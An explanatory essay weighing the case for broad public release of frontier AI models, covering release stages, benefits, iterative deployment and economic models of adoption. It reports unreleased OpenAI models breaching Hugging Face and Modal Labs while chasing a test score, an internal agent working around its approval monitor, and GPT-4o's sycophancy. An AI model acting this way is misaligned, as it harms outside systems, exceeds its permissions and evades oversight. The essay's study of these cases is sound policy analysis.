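# Whether broad public release of advanced AI is justified when accompanied by safety research

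## What the argument for public release says

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google, and each company mostly decides for itself who may use its models. Some developers, OpenAI most openly, argue for releasing powerful models widely to the public. They think the benefits outweigh the risks as long as safety research keeps up with the models' growing abilities, and that a company must raise very large sums of money to pay for both the models and the research. Some critics think the newest models are too dangerous for the public to have. Others worry more about what companies do with a model in the months before its release, and see delaying release as part of the problem.

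### From training to open weights

A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers over weeks or months, first so that the model predicts text well (pretraining) and then so that it follows instructions and completes tasks. Only the developer's training staff and automated tests run the model at this stage, and the developer can stop the run or delete the result. The trained model is a file that anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run, so the developer can withdraw it later only if no one outside the company has a copy.

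In the next stage, internal use, the developer's own staff and systems work with the model before, or without, any access for outsiders. They may use it to write code or run experiments for its successor. The developer can switch the model off at any time, though outsiders may not know it exists. Anthropic began internal use of the first version of Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, described the governance of this stage as apparently absent. The report also reviewed more than 20 legal texts and concluded that most of them could cover internal use on a broad reading, because "deploy" need not mean "release to the public".

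A limited release opens the model to chosen outside partners, such as security teams or government testers. Anthropic gave a group of partners access to Mythos under the name Project Glasswing, and four months after internal use began, the public still could not use the model. The developer can end a partner's access because the partner never receives the weights, but it cannot take back what the partner has already learned or built.

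With a public release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets other people's software send requests to it. The model still runs on the developer's machines, behind safeguards such as filters on dangerous requests and monitoring of accounts. Researchers call this kind of arrangement structured access. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), its purpose is to let the developer "enforce use policies, monitor, and revoke". OpenAI released GPT-3 this way in 2020. OpenAI (2024) gave an example of the benefits in a comment to a US government agency on open model weights. Together with Microsoft, the company had found and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running copies on their own hardware. Even after a developer revokes access,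 people keep the answers they have already received, and a rival developer can train its own model on them.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) distinguishes this from a fully open release, in which the source code and training data are public too. In either case, anyone can run the model, alter it and often strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in stages in 2019. It published a small version first, watched for misuse, and published the full weights when it saw none of significance.

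*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release options into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and describes a tension between concentrating power and mitigating risks. A model can be released to the public without being fully open. Large companies have mostly withheld the weights of their strongest models, and the argument for public release requires only the kind of access OpenAI gave to GPT-3, which people used through the developer's machines. OpenAI has not always distinguished this from open weights. In 2023 it listed its API and open-sourcing together as ways of promoting the use of AI. But a person can accept the argument for access through the developer's machines and still oppose publishing weights, because the argument relies on safeguards that someone who downloads the model can remove.

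### Misuse, misalignment and marginal risk

Misuse occurs when people use a model for a harmful purpose, such as writing phishing emails or breaking into a network. Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) makes much the same distinction, but its definition of misalignment also includes unintended side effects of actions a model takes for a user. It adds a third category, societal disruption, for rapid change that deepens inequality or social tension.

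Different measures work against misuse and misalignment. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) ties the risk of misuse to the safeguards that developers install and how they test them. He ties the risk of losing control of a model to how carefully developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Public release also matters more to misuse, because misuse needs a user with bad intentions and release multiplies users, whereas a misaligned model can do damage with no outside user. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and of the computing company Modal Labs while autonomously trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

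Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what would have happened without it. If a would-be attacker can already get the same help from a library or a rival's model, the added risk is small, however alarming the model looks on its own. OpenAI used this reasoning when it studied whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat and concluded that it posed "no significant marginal risk". The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. When several labs offer similar models, each can truthfully call the marginal risk of its own release small, while the public bears the combined risk.

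Safety research aims to reduce these harms by making models behave as intended, preventing misuse, testing for dangerous abilities, and understanding how models work internally. OpenAI says it trains models to follow safety rules, hires outsiders to attack a model before launch (red teaming), tests for dangerous abilities during and after training, and monitors real use. All of this except the monitoring can be done without releasing a model.

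### The five premises

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Wide access brings large benefits that narrow access would not.
2. Release teaches developers and society what they could not otherwise learn.
3. With safeguards, the marginal risk of release is tolerable.
4. Safety research keeps pace: knowledge of how to make models safe grows at least as fast as the models' power to do harm.
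5. This needs large amounts of capital, and raising it does not undermine premise 4.

Therefore, public release is justified.

The first two premises are the reasons for release. The third is that the downside of releasing today's model is limited, and a developer can keep making this claim about stronger models only if the fourth is true. OpenAI has made roughly this argument since its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

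OpenAI wrote there that "more usage of AI in the world will lead to good", and it expected broad access to bring better research, decentralised power and ideas from more people. That claim is about use in general, but premise 1 is a comparison and needs an alternative, such as a lab that keeps its model to itself and gives the world the medicines and software the model helps to make. In 2025 OpenAI named something close to this as an option for models too risky to release. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, rejects it as a general policy. In an interview reported in Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks* (2026), he called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off" for a single lab to hold the technology and dole out the benefits. He said the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the benefits and of people's agency. *Sam Altman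 says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he does not count catastrophe or loss of control among the acceptable bad things. Part of premise 1 is therefore a view about who should decide how people use AI, which adding up the benefits cannot settle.

OpenAI stated premise 2 most plainly in 2025, when it wrote that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It calls this practice iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of models in small steps to learn from their use and let society adjust. The company acknowledged that this approach assumes progress is continuous enough for lessons from the current system to apply to the next. It did not explain why the learning requires release to the general public rather than a large limited release.

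OpenAI has always presented premise 3 as provisional. In 2023 it wrote that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift, and that it would then change its plans significantly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written outside the labs, also judges that the benefits of frontier systems likely outweigh their marginal risks at present, and that this could change with the next generation. Neither text specifies how much risk would reverse that judgement. OpenAI did set a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for catastrophic risks. Under the rules as OpenAI described them in March 2024, it would not deploy a model rated "High" or "Critical" for dangers such as cyberattack unless mitigations brought the rating down to "Medium". The argument leaves implicit why the developer should be the one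 to draw up the scale, rate the model and decide that the remaining risk is tolerable.

The closest counterpart to premise 4 is a sentence from 2023 that says "it's important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases". This is a weaker condition than keeping pace. If safety advanced at a tenth of the speed of capability one year and a fifth the next, the ratio would double, but safety would still fall further behind. This example assumes a common scale for both kinds of progress. No such scale exists, and OpenAI conceded in 2025 that safety is harder to measure than an ability such as solving mathematics problems. It also hoped that more intelligent models would help to align their successors, but called this "not yet proven". The leaders of both companies have since voiced doubts about the pace. Altman said after the Hugging Face breach that developers might have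 to limit the speed of development to give society time to prepare. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities must advance more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Anyone who thinks a slowdown is necessary for that reason does not believe that premise 4 holds at the present speed.

One reason OpenAI gave for offering GPT-3 through an API was that selling access "helps us pay for our ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts". By November 2026 the sums had grown to the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The second half of premise 5 is the contestable part, because investors expect returns, and returns come from capable models and paying users. In 2023 OpenAI described two defences against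 pressure from investors, a cap on what shareholders could earn and a nonprofit with the power to override commercial interests. It said the cap was meant to remove the incentive to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". The 2025 statement does not mention investors.

### Three separate decisions

The argument's conclusion concerns release. Before releasing a model, a developer must decide whether to train it, and usually also whether to use it inside the company. Public debate often treats these decisions as one, as when people speak of "deploying" AI or of "slowing down". In 2023 OpenAI called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, when a model is safe to release and when to pull it from use, but not on internal use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines deployment decisions as decisions to release a system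 as a model, an application or a service. For internal deployment, it cites a separate proposal to borrow oversight rules from fields such as nuclear reactor research and work with dangerous toxins.

Training a model, using it internally and releasing it deserve separate decisions because the dangers differ. Once a capable model is trained, someone may steal the weights, whatever the developer plans to do with them. A model used internally may act against the company's wishes on the company's systems, or speed up the building of a more powerful successor that nobody outside knows about. Release adds many users, some of them malicious. Withholding a model from the public therefore removes only some of the risk. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

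A person can favour releasing AI models promptly and still want to pause AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Yet the group's post on release tentatively advises against delaying public access unless developers also slow down development and internal use, and its author would have released Mythos soon after training. If the main danger arises while a company uses a model in private to build the next one, slower development reduces the danger, but delaying only the public release leaves the outside world less able to see it coming.

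Anthropic also treated the decisions separately in the measures Amodei announced on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a frontier-advancing model and using it for research on more capable ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused general release of new advanced models.

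As of December 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly support slower development, but Altman still defends broad public access and says there is "a lot of daylight" between the two companies on regulation. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees at both companies doubt their unreleased models can be released safely. People inside the companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones.

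## What people gain from wide access

Premise 1 is a comparison of wide and narrow access, so the relevant benefit is how much more people gain from a public release than from the best alternative. That alternative might be a limited release to hospitals and universities or a public release six months later, and people would keep the models they already have either way. The total value of AI is much larger, but it would measure the benefit of release only if the alternative were no AI at all.

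The reasoning behind marginal risk applies to benefits too. If users can get almost the same help from a rival's model, the release adds little benefit and little risk. The public misses the newest abilities altogether only when every leading lab withholds its newest models.

### The price of giving up chatbots

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so sales figures miss most of what users get from them. Economists try to measure the rest as consumer surplus, the gap between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one sum, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

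More users agree to give up access as the sum offered rises, and their answers form a demand curve, which gives the share who would keep access at each price. The median user would give it up for about $11.40. The mean, which is the area under the curve up to $500, is $124.50 a month. Across 115 million adult users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the estimate over time, puts it at $183 billion for July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly.

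Answers to a hypothetical question can differ from what people would do with real money at stake, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. The bigger problem for premise 1 is that they asked about losing every AI tool, which nobody proposes. Under a delay, people keep using the previous model. Two of the survey's results hint that the typical user would not much mind the delay. People who used several tools did not value their access significantly more than people who used one, and there was no significant difference between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

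The average monthly value per user rose by $26.50 over the eight months to March 2026. By a rough calculation, if better models caused the whole rise, six months of progress was worth about $20 a month to the average user, or a sixth of the total value. Habit and wider use at work probably contributed too. The same calculation for March to July 2026 shows no gain, because the average fell. Newcomers with only a mild interest in AI may have pulled it down, so the fall does not show that the newer models were worthless to people who already relied on them.

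Of the benefits researchers have measured, this one depends most on public access, because no limited release could reach 115 million people. But it depends much more on people having a good model than on their getting the newest one quickly.

### Hours saved in science

Scientists use AI more than people in most other occupations. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined data from 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. The much-quoted average saving of almost seven hours a week covers only those who reported a net saving (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026). They put most of that time back into research. *Why AI is speeding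 up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) adds that the researchers recruited respondents through online panels, which may have over-represented heavy users of AI.

The time scientists save with AI does not turn directly into discoveries. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking what the AI had produced. Codreanu told Hall that checking differs a great deal between fields. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, whereas a biologist has to make a predicted protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system.

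Much of this gain would probably survive a limited release. Universities can vouch for their researchers, and OpenAI already runs a ChatGPT plan for academics. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 members of that plan and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. An older model may do nearly as well at much of that work. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use specialised models, such as those that predict protein structures, about as much as they use coding assistants, and a developer can release a specialised model without releasing a frontier one. In mathematics, AI companies have begun to generate proofs themselves, and anyone can read and build on a published proof without access to the model that found it.

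A weakness of limited release is that the developer must know in advance whom to admit. A plan for academics leaves out amateurs and small firms with unusual ideas, and a survey of working scientists cannot measure how much those people would have contributed.

### Diagnosis on simulated patients

The medical results look more dramatic. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO. In this system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, asking for information, ordering tests and revising their diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored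 80% and the physicians 47%.

All the cases were simulations. The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as those in the first set. The study also did not follow any patients to see whether a better diagnosis led to better health. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has given no start date.

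An earlier study came somewhat closer to practice by including the records of actual emergency patients in its tests. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel tested an OpenAI model, which matched and often outperformed doctors. The patients had already been treated, so the study assessed the model's judgement but not what happens when a hospital acts on it. *Nature Medicine* published a table of such trials with the comment *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), noting that most rely on simulated cases and "do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care".

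A hospital could use Microsoft's diagnostic system under contract, without public release. It would still want a recent model. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news article *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Public access matters more to people who have no doctor to ask. Dominic King, a vice-president for health at Microsoft AI, calls the growing gap between supply and demand for medical expertise the biggest problem in health care. A better model might greatly help a worried person alone with a chatbot, but that situation is very different from Microsoft's test, in which a panel of agents worked through prepared cases.

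### The effect on national output

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre investment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. That raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment. Including the extra spending by shareholders as share prices rose brings the effect to about 0.6%. Furman stresses that this is one model and not "the definitive truth".

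The estimate measures the effect of spending on data centres. That effect would be much the same if the data centres ran models that no outsider could use, provided that investors still paid for them. They might not, since many of them expect revenue from paying users. The estimate leaves out any gain from models making workers more productive, which is the gain relevant to access.

Economists disagree about whether that gain is visible yet. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), judge the effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far and attribute the recent pickup to causes that predate generative AI. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, concluded in March 2026 that revised national data were beginning to show an effect. Brynjolfsson agrees, but The Decoder's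 *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm and that infrastructure spending could explain the growth instead. Furman sees signs of a gain "if you squint".

Carollo and colleagues also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. A firm that hardly uses the current models would lose little if the next one arrived six months late. Intensive users would lose the most. A developer could give many of them early access through a limited release, though this would give them an advantage over smaller competitors.

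### Forecast cures and growth

Most of the benefits that lead people to accept serious risks are still in the future. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Altman also expects large benefits, and Liao and colleagues cite both men among those who raised hopes of faster scientific progress.

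These gains have not happened, so nobody has measured them. In an OpenAI survey, 97.6% of 250 respondents expected AI to bring forward an important discovery in their field, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that they were imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI. Scientists who often use AI may also be unusually hopeful about it.

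Forecasts of growth from AI vary widely. According to the review *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that the possible gain is limited by the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI can perform, and he estimates that productivity will rise by less than 0.66% over ten years. Slides by Collis, a co-author of the consumer surplus study, compare a similar figure from Acemoglu with forecasts of half a percentage point a year from the economist Tyler Cowen and one and a half points a year from Goldman Sachs, which compound to about 5% and 16% over a decade. The forecasters disagree about which tasks AI will take over, how fast firms will adopt it and how much else firms must change to benefit from it.

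Even if the optimists are right, their forecasts support building capable AI more than releasing it to everyone. A new drug reaches patients through a company that tests and manufactures it, so patients can benefit even if only the company has access to a capable model. Amodei shares these hopes but still wants development to slow down. Altman argues for wide access more as a check on concentrated power, because he objects to leaving the technology with a single lab.

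### What six months of waiting costs

How much people lose from a delay depends on whether it postpones a benefit or destroys it. Suppose a museum wants to use a new model to translate its archive, a job worth $100,000 whenever someone finishes it. If the museum values money a year from now at 3% less than money today, a six-month wait costs it about $1,500, or 1.5% of the benefit.

When a benefit accrues monthly, by contrast, people can't recover the months they miss. On the generous assumption above, a new model is worth $20 a month more to the average user than its predecessor. Going six months without it would cost each user $120, or about $14 billion across 115 million American users. That loss is substantial, but small compared with the $172 billion a year that people would lose if all their AI tools disappeared.

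Delaying access to AI is hardest to justify when it could treat illness. If a disease kills 10,000 people a year and a model would enable doctors to save all of them, 5,000 people would die during a six-month delay. Releasing the model later would not help them, which is why the story of Amodei's father is so forceful.

The number of deaths depends heavily on what would happen without a public release. If a limited release to hospitals would save 80% of those patients anyway, holding back the public release would lead to 1,000 deaths instead of 5,000. Or suppose the model's only benefit is to help researchers find the cure. If laboratory work and clinical trials set the pace, as the growing backlog of hypotheses suggests they often do, a six-month delay in access might delay the cure by only one month, leading to about 830 deaths. Withholding the model from researchers and hospitals as well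 could lead to far more.

None of these numbers is an estimate for a real model, but they show why any general claim that delay kills, or that it does almost no harm, must specify who is waiting and what they can use in the meantime. People who defend software against attacks, for example, may need a new model sooner than most. An expected-value comparison must also count the people whom a delay protects from harm, since their deaths would be just as irreversible.

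### Private gains and shared risks

The total benefit of a release can be large without reaching everyone. Someone who never uses a chatbot would still suffer from an attack on the power grid or an engineered pandemic, so a release could benefit only some people while putting everyone at risk.

This objection is partly right. By late 2025, only 56% of American adults used generative AI, and its value varied widely among users. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, half of users would give up every AI tool for a month for little more than $11, while 12% turned down even the highest offer. Counted at $500 each, that 12% account for $60 of the $124.50 average, or nearly half. Frequent use was the strongest predictor of a high valuation, and men valued access more than women did. Income made little difference, and having a college degree or living in the countryside made no significant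 difference, which suggests that the benefit is not limited to educated city-dwellers.

Non-users also bear some of the costs of building AI. Carollo and colleagues find that prices have risen for data centre inputs such as memory chips, which phones and ordinary computers also need. Furman expects the central bank to respond to the extra demand with higher interest rates, which hurt the housing market. These costs come from the building boom and would not disappear if a lab delayed one release.

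AI tools that benefit individual scientists may not benefit science as a whole. In *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that individual scientists gain from using these tools while the overall focus of science narrows. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues also reported a shift toward safer research questions.

Defenders of wide release reply that free or cheap access spreads the gains. About three-quarters of the American users in the surplus survey had no paid subscription. American users' estimated gain of $172 billion a year is many times the $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide were expected to spend on such tools in 2025. So users, not the companies, keep most of the value from consumer use. This is a good argument for public release over limited release, where the partners tend to be large organisations, although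 people with free accounts gain from a new model only if their accounts include it.

The case for wide access is weaker for the 44% who do not use AI. They can gain only indirectly, through new treatments or cheaper goods. The evidence for these benefits is the thinnest, and they depend least on public access.

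## Learning about risks by releasing in steps

The case for premise 2, that people learn things from release that they could not learn otherwise, rests on three claims about iterative deployment. Tests before release miss some harms, because real users do things that testers do not think of. Society needs time to adjust to AI, and people adjust by using it. And if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, any mistake will be small enough to correct.

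Altman now puts this more strongly than OpenAI did in 2025. At a conference in November 2026, he said that facing reality is the only way OpenAI knows of making the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：必须平衡AI安全与发展，没法让所有人满意* (2026). To support that claim, broad release has to reveal faults that neither better tests nor a limited release would have found.

### Faults that tests missed

Public release makes rare faults easier to find. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of producing even one such answer. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user had one conversation a week, the fault would occur about 500 times a week, though someone would still have to notice and report it.

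On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update that often made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One change used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

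The update had generally looked good in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users seemed to like it. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and committed to blocking future launches over behaviour problems, even when the metrics look good.

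Release exposed the fault, and OpenAI fixed it within days. But the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time and had no test for it in the launch process. Its testers had also noticed something. A larger A/B test might not have helped, because users' ratings favoured the faulty behaviour. Better tests could probably have caught the fault before launch.

The episode also exposed a gap in OpenAI's safety work. Many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had not seen as much of a year earlier and had not treated as a priority. OpenAI said it would now make this kind of use a more meaningful part of its safety work. The gap would have been much harder to find in a laboratory, where testers can measure how a model answers a lonely person but not how many lonely people will come to rely on it.

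Other faults show up when a model is used without any public release. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model, built to work on its own for long periods, after a series of incidents. It concluded that such a model can learn the blind spots of the system that approves its actions and work around them. The company rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions instead of single steps, and it turned the observed failures into new tests. Altman, defending iterative deployment, has also described the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including the one at Hugging Face, as lessons, but the models that breached Hugging Face were unreleased. Developers can learn a great deal by watching a model do real work, and they can often do that with their own staff or chosen partners.

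In The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi compares OpenAI to a drug company that sells a medicine with known safety problems and promises to learn from the patients. He wants developers to test their products first on informed volunteers in a controlled setting. Mizrahi notes that drug companies continue to study medicines after approval, so the comparison still allows for learning from wide use. But it suggests that a limited release to people who have agreed to take part should come before a public release.

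### Time to adjust

When GPT-4 came out in 2023, Altman expected it to transform the software industry immediately. It did not, because people kept buying from the same companies and using the same tools. In an August 2026 interview, summarised in 虎嗅网's *奥特曼最新采访：AI还没有到iPhone时刻，不缺技术缺交互* (2026), he called this inertia a good feature because it makes the transition slower and smoother.

If he is right, society needs time, but it is less clear that iterative deployment provides enough. Releasing a model lets people start adjusting, but the developer decides when the next one arrives. Suppose schools take three years to change how they set exams and a much better model comes out every six months. By the time the schools finish, the model they were adjusting to will be six generations old. What they learned may still be useful, but only if newer models raise similar problems. A developer could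 wait for signs that people had adapted before releasing the next model. OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety mentions giving society time but does not set this condition.

### GPT-2 and the size of a step

The third claim, that small steps keep mistakes small, goes back to OpenAI's release of GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented the model as able to write coherent paragraphs of text. The company withheld the full version, citing concerns about malicious uses, and published a much smaller one as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, or suspected a publicity stunt. Others defended the decision, as The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* did.

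In May 2019 OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release. MIT Technology Review reported that the version published in February was 8% of the full model's size and the next was about a quarter. Selected research institutions studied the full model in the meantime. OpenAI said it would "use findings from smaller models to inform the actions taken with larger ones", VentureBeat reported.

By November, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2 on a scale of ten. The full model scored 6.91, the version half its size scored 6.72, and a medium-sized version scored 6.07. OpenAI took the small difference between the first two as a reason to publish the full weights. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of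 misuse so far" and went ahead with the release. Much of this knowledge came from research partners rather than the public.

In 2025, OpenAI described the episode differently, saying that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump and had therefore treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led policy research at the company, rejected this account. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump. He feared that the new account would shift the burden of proof to people with safety concerns, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company would act.

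The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI said at the time that it was concerned about misuse, and by August it was explaining the release in almost the same terms it now uses for iterative deployment. His account is slightly oversimplified, because the company did not adopt the staged plan until three months after it announced GPT-2. In 2026 OpenAI still called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but it conceded part of his point by crediting that worry with leading the company to iterative deployment.

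GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that does not make the caution a mistake. The blogger thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the concerns look silly only in hindsight, and that the purpose of releasing in steps is to test whether a model is harmless while it is still possible to stop. OpenAI could not recall the versions it had already published, but at every stage it could withhold the next, larger one.

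Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. The last step of GPT-2's release fits that description, since the full model's text was only slightly more convincing. Trager doubts that OpenAI's later systems fit it, as some may differ greatly from anything the company released before. If a new model differs that much, developers can learn little about it from experience with the old one, and the public faces a large change all at once.

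OpenAI says its models have become steadily more useful, which gives the world time to learn from each one. thezvi replies that several of them felt like jumps, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. He expects the most dangerous jumps to be those where existing safety methods stop working, and thinks new abilities could both break those methods and raise the stakes. He still supports iterative deployment for now, provided that developers "use it in part to figure out when to stop". OpenAI acknowledges that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

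Frequent releases do not guarantee small steps. A developer would have to compare each new model with the last on the abilities that matter for harm, and treat a large difference as a reason to begin with a limited release.

### Three economic models of learning

Economists have studied how fast society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. Their models concern how widely people use AI, but a developer controls much of that when it chooses between a limited and a public release. The models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of the harm.

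Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that learning takes only time. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. Three quantities describe the danger:

- μ is the current probability that the technology will lead to a disaster, given that none has happened yet.
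- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is going to be one.
- η is the probability that a sector already using the technology cannot switch back.

Each year without a disaster lowers μ, at a rate of λμ(1 − μ). In the economists' main example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear (so λ is 0.05), and η is one half. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. Output grows by 2% a year with the old technology and 2.6% with the new one, but a disaster would cause damage of one to five times a sector's output, which makes waiting worthwhile. Under these assumptions, their formula implies that only about 3% of sectors would use the new technology after 20 years, and nearly 80% after 40.

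If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Adoption is slower because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. When growth is fast, most of the benefit also lies far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of it. When the possible damage is small, faster growth leads to faster adoption instead.

These timescales depend heavily on how long the harm takes to appear. If a disaster took two years on average instead of 20, the same formula would give full adoption in about 12 years. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the right values. They also assume that people can recognise many misuses without wide adoption, though they grant that early use might speed up learning.

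Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people learn about harms only if AI is used. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of possible users who adopt AI.

Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that it does damage of 3 if it is harmful, and that the probability of its being harmful is 35%. In a single period the expected result is 1 − 0.35 × 3, a loss of 0.05, so a planner would not adopt it. Now suppose that full adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and that the planner can withdraw it if it is. There is a 65% chance that it is safe and brings the benefit again in the second period. If the planner values the second period at 90% of the first, that adds 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.59. This outweighs the expected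 loss in the first period, so fast adoption is now the better choice.

If people who adopt AI cannot give it up, full adoption with the same numbers gives an expected loss, because the planner learns the truth too late to act on it. The best choice is then to let about half of the possible users adopt it and extend it to the rest if no harm appears. Irreversibility therefore makes an optimist in this model more cautious than learning alone would, but a trial can still be worthwhile for a pessimist.

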